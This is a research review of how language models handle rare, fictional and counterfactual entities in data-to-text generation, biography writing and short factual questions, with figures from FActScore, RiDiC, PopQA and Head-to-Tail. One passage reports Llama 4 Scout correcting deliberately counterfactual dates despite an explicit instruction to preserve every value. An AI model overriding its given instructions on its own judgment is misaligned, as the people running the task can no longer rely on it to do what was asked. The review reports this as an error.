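The 2024 GEM shared task, a competition between research teams, used the same three versions. In its example, the factual triple gives Barack Obama's birth year as 1961, the counterfactual one gives Lady Gaga's as 1961, and the fictional one gives the birth year of an invented person, Wonyer Lator, as 4397. A fictional name is an extreme case of rarity, since no model can have learned anything about the person. A counterfactual triple poses a different problem, because the model may have learned a lot about the entity, including something that contradicts the input.

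People rated each text from 1 to 7 for omissions, additions, grammar and fluency, so the results do not depend on similarity to a reference text. Sedoc, Mille and colleagues (2025), in *The 2024 GEM Shared Task on Multilingual Data-to-Text Generation*, describe the overall drop on counterfactual and fictional inputs as "rather moderate". The table shows how well three of the systems avoided additions in English, according to these ratings. SaarLST uses the language model Mixtral, OSU CompLing uses a version of Llama 2 with extra training for the task, and RDFpyrealb uses handwritten rules instead of a language model.

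| System | Factual | Counterfactual | Fictional |
|---|---|---|---|
| SaarLST | 5.88 | 5.33 | 5.76 |
| OSU CompLing | 4.91 | 4.49 | 4.28 |
| RDFpyrealb | 5.27 | 5.19 | 5.25 |

SaarLST had the highest ratings overall, but its ratings fell much more with counterfactual facts than with invented names. Ratings for OSU CompLing, a weaker system, fell more with invented names. The rule-based system is a useful control because it handles Obama and Wonyer Lator in the same way. Its ratings barely changed, though they should have fallen if raters had simply disliked strange statements. The other systems' ratings therefore probably fell because of changes in what the models wrote.

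The same ratings suggest that scores like those in TailNLG, which reward resemblance to human-written texts, are a poor measure of faithfulness. Sedoc and colleagues included some of WebNLG's human-written texts among the outputs, without changing the instructions to raters. Five of the seven systems got higher ratings than the human texts both for avoiding omissions and for avoiding additions.

### Obscure facts and larger models

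Most of the GEM systems used small models, and all of them now look dated. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on nine newer models with 1.7 to 122 billion parameters. They made triples from the answers to questions that Czech and Slovak speakers had written about local topics. There were 1,023 factual sets of one to nine triples, and 912 of them also had counterfactual and fictional versions. Each model wrote out every set in English, Czech, Slovak and Upper Sorbian, a language related to Czech with about 25,000 speakers.

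The researchers first asked the models whether each set was factual, counterfactual or fictional. The three smallest models were right 33% to 36% of the time, about the same as random guessing. The best model, gpt-oss-120b, reached only 54%. It often could not tell real local facts from invented ones, yet the texts it wrote from both had an average faithfulness score of 4.96 out of 5.

Another language model, Kimi K3, gave these scores. On average, fictional versions scored 0.03 lower than factual ones, and counterfactual versions scored 0.05 lower. In the table, smaller models had a slightly larger gap, but model size affected scores far more than the type of input did.

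| Models | Factual | Fictional | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 100 billion parameters | 4.94 | 4.92 | 4.92 |
| Medium | 4.78 | 4.76 | 4.73 |
| Small | 3.80 | 3.75 | 3.73 |

Even these small gaps may come from the judge. Kochelka and colleagues rated 648 outputs by hand and found that Kimi scored them higher than they did, by 0.35 points on factual inputs but only 0.16 on counterfactual ones. The difference between those figures is about four times the counterfactual penalty, although the hand-rated sample deliberately included many poor outputs. With DeepSeek V4 Pro as the judge, the counterfactual penalty rose to 0.18, but DeepSeek's scores matched the human ratings much less closely than Kimi's did on outputs held back for a final check. A team that had used only DeepSeek could easily have reported that models are less faithful to counterfactual facts than to real ones.

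Models sometimes override the input. One counterfactual triple gave 2013 as the date of the Battle of White Mountain, which was fought near Prague in 1620. Llama 4 Scout wrote 1620, although it was told to preserve every value exactly. It also rejected 1848 as the release date of an album by the Czech singer Karel Kryl because he had not yet been born. Both corrections are sensible, but they are errors in this task. Such errors should be less common with rare entities, because the model has to know something about the subject to make them.

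Kimi found unsupported information in 12.8% of the small models' outputs when the model had classed the input as fictional, compared with 3.6% when it had classed the input as factual. The 12.8% mostly describes one model, Tiny Aya, which classed 78% of its inputs as fictional, while the other two small models did so for 1% and 20%. The gap is therefore not good evidence that small models in general react more strongly to unfamiliar facts.

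As in TailNLG, language had a much larger effect. Small models scored 4.70 in English but 1.43 in Upper Sorbian, often because they answered in the wrong language or copied the triples unchanged. Large models still scored 4.85 in Upper Sorbian.

The study's factual sets are all about local topics, so it compares obscure facts with invented ones and includes no famous entities. If models do better with London than with any moderately obscure Czech town, this experiment would not show it.

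*Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (2026) includes error counts for three Qwen3 models given Wikidata triples but no examples. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, found an average of 0.98 errors per output for the model with 1.7 billion parameters, 0.59 for the 8-billion model and 0.53 for the 32-billion model. Statements that contradicted the triples fell from 0.30 per output in the smallest model to 0.11 in the largest, but statements that the triples neither supported nor contradicted averaged 0.28 in both. Larger models may therefore misread the input less often but still add unsupported material. The counts do not separate rare entities from well-known ones, but they provide a measurement that TailNLG lacks.

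### Unfamiliar relations

An unfamiliar relation can cause more trouble than an unfamiliar name. In *Beyond the Metrics*, Draetta, Stranisci and colleagues (2025) developed GRADES, a framework for evaluating each step of a system that answers questions from a database. They applied it to a system for questions about literature, whose database includes many little-known writers. For the step that turns triples into sentences, they took three models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, trained them further on examples from WebNLG, and checked 50 outputs from each by hand.

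Between 25% and 32% of the outputs contradicted the triples, but the models almost never omitted or invented anything. The most regular errors involved the relation "publishing language", which does not appear in WebNLG. From the triple *French, publishing language, Rosa Montero*, one model wrote that Montero, a Spanish novelist, is a French publisher. The triple itself is confusing because its subject is the language and its object is the writer, so a model could make the same mistake with a well-known writer such as Victor Hugo.

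Draetta, Stranisci and colleagues also suggest that the models struggled with rare entities, but they base this on two examples. A model correctly described *Mark Twain's Burlesque Autobiography* as a book, but wrote that *This is Not the End of the Book* "is a topic in books". Wikidata has 47 triples about the first work and no entry for the second. The second title also reads like a sentence and contains the word "book", which could cause this error however famous the work was. The models also altered some names and titles. Rarity could plausibly make such changes more common, but the researchers did not compare how often they occurred in rare and well-known works.

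Nikiforovskaya, Soto-Martinez and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning, Prompting and RAG for Knowledge Graph-to-Russian Text Generation*, tested new entities and new relations separately. They compared a model fine-tuned on the Russian version of WebNLG with Llama-3.1-8B, which was given only four examples in its prompt. The scores are BLEU, from 0 to 100.

| Test set | Fine-tuned model | Llama-3.1-8B |
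|---|---|---|
| WebNLG, familiar entities and relations | 53.7 | 32.2 |
| WebNLG, new entities | 23.6 | 30.1 |
| KELM, new entities | 17.7 | 21.4 |
| KELM, new entities and relations | 16.1 | 16.2 |

The fine-tuned model lost more than half of its score when the entities were new, while Llama lost about two points. "New" means absent from the Russian training examples, so even a famous entity can count as new. The result shows that a model can depend heavily on the names in its fine-tuning data, but it is weak evidence about the effect of fame. Llama's low scores on KELM, a separate collection of Wikidata triples, are also hard to interpret, because each KELM item has one reference text, compared with almost three for the new-entity items in WebNLG, and BLEU tends to be higher when there are more references to match. The fall from 21.4 to 16.2 within KELM is better evidence that unfamiliar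 relations make the task harder.

Another problem with names in this experiment was that the triples were in English, but the models needed Russian versions. Nikiforovskaya and colleagues took these from Wikidata where they could, but in one of their other test sets they found Russian labels for only 12% of the entities and relations. Entities without a Russian label rarely had a Russian Wikipedia page either. A model writing about such an entity in Russian has to work out how to spell the name, because the input does not include the Russian spelling.

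### Recognising a rare entity in a text

In entity linking, the model receives a sentence and has to decide which database entry each name refers to. The sentence supplies the name and some context, but the model has to use what it learned in training to identify the entity. Boscariol, Bulla and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of LLMs on Long-tail Entity Linking in Historical Documents*, tested three models on 928 sentences from nineteenth-century music periodicals, asking for the title of each entity's Wikipedia page. They conclude that the models performed "encouragingly well" on long-tail entities.

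ReLiK, the system used for comparison, is a specialised program for the same task. Recall is the share of entities in the text that a system linked correctly, and precision is the share of its links that were correct.

| System | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| ReLiK | 72.8% | 45.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 48.6% | 58.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 47.3% | 60.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 34.9% | 40.1% |

The two larger models found more entities than ReLiK but made many more wrong links. Some of those links may have been reasonable, because the scoring counted a link as wrong if the annotators had not marked that entity or if the title had even one wrong character.

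These figures cover all the entities in the test. For entities with at most 20 Wikidata triples, ReLiK's recall was about 15%. The larger language models did better, but their recall was still below 30%, and Boscariol and colleagues call the results unsatisfactory. "Encouragingly well" fairly describes the models' performance compared with ReLiK's, but not how often they recognised the rarest entities.

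In one error, GPT-3.5 and Llama-3-70B both linked a sentence's mention of the "Teatro Santo Augustino in Genoa", meaning the Teatro Sant'Agostino, to the Teatro Carlo Felice, a more famous theatre in the same city. A model that only had to turn triples about the Teatro Sant'Agostino into sentences could have avoided this mistake by copying the name.

### A test that would isolate rarity

None of these experiments varies only the entity's fame. Swapping names comes closest, but putting a famous name into a set of facts about an obscure person usually makes the facts false. The model may then have trouble because the facts contradict what it has learned, not because the name is famous.

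Researchers could avoid this by using facts that are true of both a famous entity and a rare one. For example, Pablo Picasso was a painter born in Málaga, and so were many people who appear in few texts. The same two triples would be true of either name. The names should come from the same language, have about the same number of tokens and indicate gender equally clearly. A third version with an invented name would show whether a rare but real painter is any harder to write about than one who does not exist.

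People who do not know which entities count as rare should check the outputs against the triples the model was given, counting omissions, additions, wrong relations and altered names separately. Rarity could affect each type of error differently, and additions might even be more common for a well-known entity such as Picasso.

The test would also have to be large, because recent models make few errors when they have the facts. Suppose 3% of outputs about famous entities and 5% of outputs about rare ones contain an error. Researchers would need about 1,500 separate items of each kind for an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference, although closely matching the famous and rare items could reduce that number. TailNLG has 615 sets of triples in each language, too few to reliably detect a difference that small.

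## Tests in which the model writes from memory

When a model has only a name to work from, it writes nearly as much about rare entities as about well-known ones, but makes more unsupported statements about the rare ones. Researchers have found this pattern with people, rivers, natural disasters and cars. The size of the difference is less certain, partly because a description of a rare entity is hard to check when few sources cover it.

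### How researchers score a description

Long descriptions often mix true and false statements, so a single verdict on the whole text would not be very informative. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, scored each piece of information separately. Many later studies have adapted their method, which has five steps:

1. Give a model a name and ask for a description. Min and colleagues wrote "Tell me a bio of", followed by the name.
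2. Split the reply into atomic facts, which are short statements that each contain one piece of information.
3. Look for evidence about each fact in a chosen source, such as Wikipedia.
4. Mark each fact as supported or not supported by that source.
5. Divide the number of supported facts by the total number of facts.

The result is the reply's factual precision:

factual precision = supported atomic facts / all atomic facts

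Suppose a model writes that Doğan Güzel is a Turkish cartoonist who was born in Ankara and created *Qirix*. That sentence contains four atomic facts: his nationality, occupation, birthplace and comic strip. If the source confirms three of them but does not mention Ankara, the factual precision is 75%.

A model's overall score is the average precision of its replies. If one reply has 3 supported facts out of 4 and another has 10 out of 40, the average is 50%, even though only 13 of the 44 facts (30%) are supported. The average excludes replies in which the model abstains.

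The method assumes that nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a fact, that every fact matters equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, makes the same assumptions. Equal weighting is a simplification, because getting someone's occupation wrong misleads a reader much more than getting the month of an award wrong, but both errors count the same.

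Precision also doesn't measure omissions. Min and colleagues reproduce a biography of Mary I of England that scores well but leaves out how she returned to the line of succession and became queen.

### People, and names from real conversations

Min and colleagues asked an early version of ChatGPT for biographies of 183 people with Wikipedia pages and paid freelancers to check the replies. Its overall precision was 58%, ranging from 80% for the people who appeared most often in training text to 16% for those who appeared least often. It gave no biography for 14% of the people, and the scores exclude those cases.

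Facts near the end of a reply were less accurate than those near the beginning. The researchers suggest this is because biographies tend to open with common information such as nationality and profession, and because an early mistake can lead to further ones. A correct first sentence is therefore only weak evidence that the rest is correct.

In *WildHallucinations*, Zhao, Goyal and colleagues (2024) asked models to describe about 7,900 entities that people had mentioned in real conversations with chatbots. Just over half had no Wikipedia page, so the researchers checked the descriptions against web pages instead. They counted a description as correct only if these pages supported every fact in it. By this measure, models without web search did worse on rarer names, with rarity judged by perplexity. Models also did worse on entities without a Wikipedia page.

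Abstention can also affect average precision. Claude 3 Haiku had the highest average of the 15 models, at 93.4%, but it answered for only 73% of the entities. On the 5,891 entities for which all of the top five models answered, GPT-4o averaged 95.1% and Haiku 93.7%. Only 40% of GPT-4o's descriptions of those entities had no unsupported facts.

Precision can be high partly because some facts are trivial. Zhao and colleagues show a description of the University of Cambridge from which the software twice extracted the fact that the university is a university. Trivial facts also raise precision for rare entities, because a model with no information about a river except that it is a river can still produce a few correct statements about it.

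### Rivers, disasters and car models

RiDiC is a larger test, with 3,000 entities in three popularity tiers. Braslavski and colleagues asked for English descriptions from two small models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, and from GPT-5, a much more capable OpenAI model from 2025. They also asked for Chinese descriptions of the 1,838 entities with a Chinese Wikipedia page. A language model then split each reply into facts and compared each fact with up to five paragraphs of evidence.

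The table gives average precision in English for head, torso and tail entities, in that order, with each entity's own Wikipedia page as the only evidence.

| Model | Rivers | Disasters | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.58 / 0.42 / 0.25 | 0.72 / 0.70 / 0.43 | 0.53 / 0.48 / 0.32 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.61 / 0.45 / 0.27 | 0.74 / 0.70 / 0.42 | 0.58 / 0.49 / 0.35 |
| GPT-5 | 0.74 / 0.63 / 0.50 | 0.88 / 0.85 / 0.63 | 0.77 / 0.72 / 0.63 |

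Precision falls from head to torso and again from torso to tail for every model in every category. Llama's precision is 57% lower for tail rivers than for head rivers, and the drop is about 40% for disasters and cars. GPT-5's precision drops by 32% for rivers, 28% for disasters and 18% for cars. Rarity therefore lowers precision less in the more capable model, but 37% to 50% of GPT-5's claims about tail entities are still unsupported.

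For disasters, nearly all of the drop occurs between torso and tail, so comparing only head and torso would have shown almost no effect of popularity. The head figure for disasters is less certain than the others because that tier contains only 20 events.

Precision also varied by location, though not consistently. GPT-5's precision for rivers was 0.62 in the Americas and 0.45 in Europe, but for disasters it was 0.66 in the Americas and 0.74 in Europe. These averages combine all three tiers, so popularity may explain some of the differences.

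### Why the length of a reply is a poor warning

As the averages below show, GPT-5 writes only slightly less about rivers it has little information about, so the length of a description gives readers little hint that the information is lacking. The last two rows are estimates made by multiplying the average number of facts by the average precision.

| GPT-5's descriptions of rivers | Head | Tail |
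|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Atomic facts | 30.0 | 27.2 |
| Supported facts | 22.2 | 13.6 |
| Unsupported facts | 7.8 | 13.6 |

Descriptions of tail rivers contain 9% fewer facts than descriptions of head rivers, but about 74% more unsupported facts. A typical description has about two unsupported facts in every three sentences for a head river and almost three in every two sentences for a tail river.

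The contrast is even clearer for disasters. GPT-5 gives about 25 facts in both tiers, but the number of unsupported facts rises from about 3 for well-known disasters to about 9 for rare ones. For cars, it gives about 27 facts in both tiers, and the number of unsupported facts rises from about 6 to about 10.

These figures are the main evidence that readers cannot rely on length as a warning. Someone who asks about the Pequonnock River, one of the tail rivers in RiDiC, might get ten sentences, which looks like a full answer. They have no reason to know that a description of the Rio Grande would probably be two sentences longer.

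The wording also changes a little. Braslavski and colleagues combined the replies in each tier and counted the different words. Vocabulary was less varied for rare disasters and rivers, but hardly differed for cars. This suggests that models reuse more stock phrases when they describe rare entities. Readers would have to compare many descriptions to notice this, but most read only one.

### Errors in river length

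Marking facts as supported or unsupported treats small and large errors the same. To measure the size of errors, Braslavski and colleagues extracted river lengths from the English replies and compared them with the lengths in Wikidata. The table gives the average error as a percentage of the Wikidata length.

| Model | Head | Torso | Tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 6.6% | 10.5% | 63.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.5% | 21.5% | 80.2% |
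| GPT-5 | 10.1% | 3.8% | 16.9% |

The two small models are fairly accurate on famous rivers, but their average errors on rare rivers are so large that the lengths they give are of little use. GPT-5 does much better on rare rivers. Rare rivers tend to be shorter, so a 20 km error is a larger percentage of their length, but errors in kilometres also increase. GPT-5's root-mean-square error, an average that gives extra weight to large mistakes, rises from 51 km for famous rivers to 99 km for rare ones. Llama's rises from 84 km to 223 km.

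GPT-5's percentage error was higher for head rivers than for torso rivers, which is odd and may come from a few extreme cases. Wikidata contains mistakes. In September 2025, it listed the Chicago River's length as 1.6 miles, while Wikipedia listed 156. A model that correctly answered 156 miles would have an error of 9,650% against the Wikidata record, enough to distort the average for a tier.

GPT-5 also seems to leave out lengths more often when a river is rare. The researchers could compare lengths for 507 tail rivers in Qwen's replies but only 420 in GPT-5's, so GPT-5 gave no length that the software could recognise for at least 87 tail rivers with a recorded length. For head rivers, the minimum is 5 out of 81. Leaving out an uncertain length is useful caution, but a reader is unlikely to notice the omission.

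### When an unsupported fact may be true

A claim can be true even if the source does not mention it. Many rare entities have short Wikipedia pages, so a checker that relies on those pages may reject true claims about them more often.

In one reply, GPT-5 wrote that Tropical Storm Edouard brought heavy rain and localised flooding to coastal Texas and Louisiana. The checker marked both claims as unsupported when its only evidence was the storm's own page, but as supported after Braslavski and colleagues added pages from a Wikipedia search.

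Human checkers can make the same mistake. Min and colleagues describe a case in which annotators rejected the statement that Zamfir Arbore had worked for the Romanian newspaper *Românul*. His Wikipedia page did not mention this work, but the newspaper's page did.

In a manual review, Zhao and colleagues found that between 19% and 27% of the facts marked unsupported were not real errors. In *Beyond Questions*, which tested 20 newer models, the checker found that the evidence contradicted 7% of all statements and could not settle another 44%. Some of that 44% must be true, but a reader cannot assume that most of it is, because there is often nothing on record to contradict a detailed invention about an obscure person.

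This objection could explain part of RiDiC's gap between head and tail rivers, but to explain all of it, unsupported facts would have to be true far more often for tail rivers than for head rivers. GPT-5's unsupported share is 26% for head rivers and 50% for tail rivers. To bring the tail share down to 26% as well, 48% of the unsupported tail facts would have to be true, and all of the unsupported head facts would have to be false. If a quarter were true in both tiers, the gap would shrink from 24 percentage points to 18.

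The extra evidence from the Wikipedia search offers a partial test. These are GPT-5's English results with and without it.

| Entities and evidence | Head | Tail | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivers, own page | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Rivers, with search | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.13 |
| Disasters, own page | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.25 |
| Disasters, with search | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| Cars, own page | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.14 |
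| Cars, with search | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.08 |

The gap falls by almost half in each category, mostly because scores for head entities drop, so the result supports the objection less strongly than the size of the change suggests. For rivers, the head score falls by 0.08 while the tail score rises by 0.03. For disasters and cars, the tail scores also fall slightly.

Extra evidence should not make a fact lose support it already had. This probably happens because the checker receives only the five paragraphs that the software ranks highest, so less relevant search results can displace useful paragraphs from the entity's own page. The smaller gap therefore partly results from a flaw in the checking. If each river tier keeps the better of its two scores, the gap is 0.21, close to the original figure.

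The gap also shrinks less for the small models. For rivers, it falls from 0.33 to 0.26 for Llama and from 0.34 to 0.26 for Qwen. Thin evidence probably makes the effect of rarity look somewhat larger than it is, especially for GPT-5, but the search results do not suggest that thin evidence explains most of the effect. The search would miss any true facts that appear nowhere on Wikipedia, which may include details from a local history or a government survey.

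### How good the checkers are

The English checker in RiDiC was Llama-3.1-8B, which is the same size as one of the models under test and much weaker than GPT-5. It worked from evidence rather than memory, but it still had to find the right sentence and interpret it correctly.

Min and colleagues found that the best automatic checkers gave overall scores within two percentage points of those from humans. But a checker that accepts ten false facts and rejects ten true ones will produce the right total, because the errors cancel out. Even when the overall score is accurate, a comparison of tiers can mislead if the checker wrongly accepts or wrongly rejects more facts about rare entities than about well-known ones.

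The Chinese results are even less reliable. Braslavski and colleagues tested their Chinese checker, Qwen2.5-7B, on a translation of the FActScore biographies. It gave an average precision of 53.9%, while human checkers gave 61.7%.

In the main experiment, GPT-5's precision in Chinese fell from 0.50 for head rivers to 0.35 for tail rivers, from 0.45 to 0.39 for disasters and from 0.45 to 0.40 for cars. Adding search results then reduced the tail scores to 0.15, 0.15 and 0.27. The descriptions had not changed, so the checking process must have caused this second drop. For all three models, the gap between head and tail runs in the same direction in Chinese as in English, but its size in Chinese means little.

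### A larger model and evidence from the web

*Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) is mainly about stopping models from copying copyrighted text, but it also tests whether the technique damages factual accuracy. The researchers asked for biographies of the same 183 people as in FActScore. They checked each claim using a wider source, Google search, and a stronger checker, gpt-4.1-mini.

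One technique combines the predictions of a large model, Llama 3.1 70B, with those of a small model trained only on openly licensed text. As the large model's influence increased, precision rose for everyone until it reached about the level the large model achieved alone. For rare and very rare people, it levelled off at "substantially lower precision" than for well-known people. Llama 3.1 70B's precision across all 183 people was 52%.

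This makes it less likely that the popularity gap comes only from weak checkers or from reliance on a single Wikipedia page, although rare people also have fewer web pages. The prompt asked for only "factual information that you are confident in", but Llama 3.1 70B was a pretrained model without instruction tuning. An instruction-tuned model might have responded by writing less about rare people.

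The small model, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored only 9%, and its precision was similarly low in every frequency group. A popularity gap can appear only if a model gets a fair amount right about famous people, so a small gap does not always mean that the model describes rare people well.

One of the paper's examples shows that a biography's style is a poor guide to its accuracy. Llama 3.1 70B correctly described Alma Katsu as an American writer of historical fiction and supernatural thrillers. Comma 7B, a smaller model, described her as a pioneering artist who lived from 1 February 1894 to 1 January 1985. Both texts are fluent, and the exact dates make the false one look well researched.

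### Newer models with permission to write less

*Beyond Questions* tested GPT-5.4, a 2026 model, along with DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 4 Scout. The prompt asked each model to list everything it knew about an entity as triples instead of prose. It suggested 50 to 100 facts or more for very popular subjects and perhaps 5 or 10 for less popular ones, and asked for an empty list if the model did not know the subject.

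The table compares entities with fewer than 20 Wikidata statements, 20 to 49, and at least 50, in that order. Coverage is the share of the reference sources' facts that the model's list included.

| Model | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.69 / 0.64 / 0.62 | 0.34 / 0.34 / 0.47 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.37 / 0.43 / 0.48 | 0.35 / 0.37 / 0.47 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.46 / 0.43 / 0.43 | 0.09 / 0.09 / 0.09 |

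DeepSeek shows the usual pattern, but GPT-5.4 is slightly more precise about the least popular entities. One likely reason is that it gives only high-confidence facts about obscure entities but adds less certain details about well-known ones. Claude Opus 4.6 shows a similar trade-off between caution and coverage in another experiment in the same paper. At low reasoning effort, it returned empty lists for 90 of 500 entities, and 71% of its statements were supported. At high effort, it returned only 15 empty lists, but precision fell to 54%.

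GPT-5.4's result is encouraging, but it does not show that the model would describe rare entities more accurately in ordinary prose, because a request for a description does not usually invite an empty reply. The least popular group was also not very obscure, since every entity had at least 10 Wikidata statements and a Wikipedia article of at least 2,000 characters. The difference in precision is only 7 percentage points, based on 500 statements per group, and Llama 4 Scout, one of the three models under test, did the checking.

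GPT-5.4 still made confident errors under these conditions. When asked about the Donald L. Conner House, it named Bruce Goff as the architect and placed the house in Norman, Oklahoma. The reference source contradicted both claims. Goff was a well-known architect who taught in Norman, so the two errors were consistent with each other and could convince someone who had never heard of the house. Gemini 3.1 Pro got the architect, address and construction year right when given the same prompt.

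The same paper includes 100 entities that do not exist, such as the "International Airport of Andorra" and the "Gulf of Varennes". The correct response for each is an empty list. GPT-5.4 produced statements for 22 of them, DeepSeek for 43 and Llama 4 Scout for 91. DeepSeek wrote 1,944 statements, or about 45 for each entity it failed to reject, which is roughly the number the prompt had suggested for very popular subjects.

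## Tests with short factual questions

Short questions let researchers choose which fact the model has to supply. A question about Dante's birthplace has one answer to check, while a description of Dante might contain thirty statements the model chose. Researchers can therefore ask thousands of questions and compare rare and well-known entities more precisely than with descriptions. In three studies from 2022 and 2023, accuracy fell as facts or entities became rarer. Newer models answer many more hard questions correctly, but the newer tests do not directly compare rare entities with well-known ones.

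### Counting the documents behind an answer

*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) compared models' accuracy on questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions with the number of relevant documents in their training text. The researchers counted a document as relevant if it mentioned both the entity in the question and the answer, such as Dante and Florence. The main models were BLOOM, with up to 176 billion parameters, and GPT-Neo, with up to 20 billion. Much better models have long since replaced both families, but the researchers could count the documents because the training text for BLOOM and GPT-Neo is public.

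On TriviaQA, the largest BLOOM model answered 25% of questions correctly when there were about 10 relevant documents and more than 55% when there were about 10,000. The document counts are approximate. When Kandpal and colleagues read 300 of the documents, only 33% contained enough information to answer the question, 27% contained something related, and 40% were no help.

Accuracy depended more on how many documents mentioned the entity and the answer together than on how many mentioned either one. When fewer than five documents mentioned both, accuracy did not correlate with how often the entity in the question appeared. An obscure fact about a famous person may therefore be as hard for a model as a fact about an obscure person.

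Questions about rare facts might also be harder for some other reason, so the researchers trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice. The first version trained on all of C4, a large collection of web pages. For the second, they chose 100 TriviaQA questions from each frequency range and deleted every document relevant to them, about 30% of the collection. The second version did much worse on questions that originally had many relevant documents. The two versions scored about the same on questions that originally had few, because the first version had already done badly on them.

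This is good evidence that the documents caused the higher accuracy on common facts. The second version also trained for 30% fewer steps, but that made it only slightly worse overall. The experiment shows less about rare facts because the first version answered so few questions about them correctly that deleting documents could not lower its accuracy much.

Kandpal and colleagues also estimated how large a model would have to be to do well on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents. BLOOM's accuracy on these questions rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of its size. By extending this line, the researchers estimated that a model would need more than a quintillion (10¹⁸) parameters to match human accuracy, although the paper's introduction mentions a quadrillion (10¹⁵). Even the lower figure is more than 5,000 times the size of the largest model tested. The estimate assumes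 that training data and methods stay the same. Developers have since changed both, so it is not a useful forecast for current models.

### Page views and model size

Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, used Wikipedia page views to measure an entity's popularity. They built the 14,000 questions in PopQA from a sample of Wikidata triples with 16 types of relation. They then tested ten models from the OPT, GPT-Neo and GPT-3 families, all now obsolete. GPT-3 answered 35% of the questions correctly, and the largest GPT-Neo model answered 25%.

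The 4,000 questions about the least popular entities were much harder:

| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| GPT-Neo, 6 billion parameters | 15% |
| GPT-Neo, 20 billion parameters | 16% |
| GPT-3, roughly 175 billion parameters | 19% |

Mallen and colleagues concluded that larger models mainly improve on popular entities. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular entities, accuracy rose from 15% to 19% with a model about 30 times the size. That gain is small for such an increase in size, though with this many questions it is too large to be chance.

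Kandpal and colleagues, by contrast, describe larger models as "highly beneficial" for rare facts. The two studies' results are more similar than this wording suggests, since both found that accuracy on rare facts rises slowly with model size. The studies also define rarity differently. Kandpal and colleagues count a fact with 90 relevant documents as rare, but many PopQA facts may appear in far fewer.

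Even the 15% overstates what the smaller model knew, because some answers are easy to guess. Models often answered "red" when asked for an object's colour. Their accuracy on questions about countries was high and hardly changed with popularity, probably because names contain clues. A model with no information about Doğan Güzel could guess from his name that he is Turkish. Film directors are much harder to guess, and accuracy on those questions rose clearly with page views. A low average can therefore combine successful guesses on some relations with very little knowledge of others.

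### Head, torso and tail

Head-to-Tail, the benchmark from Sun and colleagues, has 18,171 questions, divided about equally among head, torso and tail entities. The researchers tested 16 models, including GPT-4, ChatGPT and several versions of Llama and Falcon. They instructed each model to answer briefly, or to reply "unsure" if it was not confident. The models all date from 2023 or earlier, and newer ones have replaced them.

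The table gives the percentages of correct, wrong and "unsure" answers, in that order. The "unsure" figures include empty replies.

| Entities | GPT-4 | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Head | 40.3 / 23.3 / 36.4 | 16.2 / 30.3 / 53.5 |
| Torso | 33.4 / 19.7 / 46.9 | 13.2 / 33.0 / 53.8 |
| Tail | 19.0 / 15.9 / 65.1 | 6.1 / 38.6 / 55.3 |

GPT-4 gave fewer wrong answers about rare (tail) entities than about well-known (head) ones, but only because it declined to answer many more of the questions about them. When it answered, it was wrong 37% of the time for head entities and 46% of the time for tail entities. Llama 2 declined about equally often however well known the entity was, and the share of its answers that were wrong rose from 65% for head entities to 86% for tail entities.

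In one error, GPT-4 answered that the computer scientist Josef Kittler received his doctorate from the University of Surrey, where he became a professor. The correct answer was Cambridge.

Accuracy also varied widely by subject area. GPT-4 correctly answered 59% of questions about head films and people in film, 55% for the torso and only 11% for the tail. In the academic category, which covers scholars, articles, journals and conferences, it correctly answered 16% even for the head, compared with 27% for tail entities in the general category drawn from DBpedia. An entity may be well known within a specialist field without many people writing about it.

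Rare relations had no consistent effect across the 16 models, although unfamiliar relations clearly caused errors when models had to turn triples into sentences. Sun and colleagues suggest that a relation's name usually makes its meaning clear, and that facts with rare relations are often about well-known entities. If so, the well-known entities may have offset the difficulty of the rare relations.

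Results also depend on how readily a model guesses. The standard prompt included one answered question as an example. When the researchers replaced it with one that used the same template as the test question, ChatGPT's correct answers about tail entities rose from 9.5% to 15.4%, but its wrong answers rose even more, from 10.5% to 20.2%. The new example gave ChatGPT no information about the entity, so the standard prompt must have failed to draw out some correct answers. Accuracy on short questions therefore doesn't directly measure how many facts a model has stored.

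### AA-Omniscience and its three measures

The best recent results come from AA-Omniscience, a benchmark by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Its first version (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. Models answer without web search or other tools, and their prompt states that declining is better than giving a wrong answer.

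Another model marks each reply as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. One question asks for the energy content of coal coke to one decimal place. The correct answer is 24.8, so 25 is partly correct and 28.0 is incorrect.

If there are n questions, c correct answers and i incorrect answers, the three measures are:

accuracy = c / n

index = 100 × (c − i) / n

hallucination rate = i / (n − c)

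The index ranges from −100 to 100. It is zero if a model gives as many wrong answers as right ones, or if it declines every question. Counting only correct answers would reward guessing over declining, because only a guess could earn a point.

The hallucination rate is easy to misread because it leaves out the questions that the model answered correctly. Suppose a model has an accuracy of 68% and a hallucination rate of 70%. Out of 100 questions, it answers 68 correctly. Of the other 32, it answers 70%, or about 22, incorrectly, and it declines the remaining 10 or so or answers them only partly correctly. It is therefore wrong on about 22% of all questions, not 70%, and its index is 68 − 22 = 46.

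Sun and colleagues also use the term "hallucination rate", but they divide wrong answers by all questions. By their definition, the model in this example would have a rate of 22%.

### Results in late 2026

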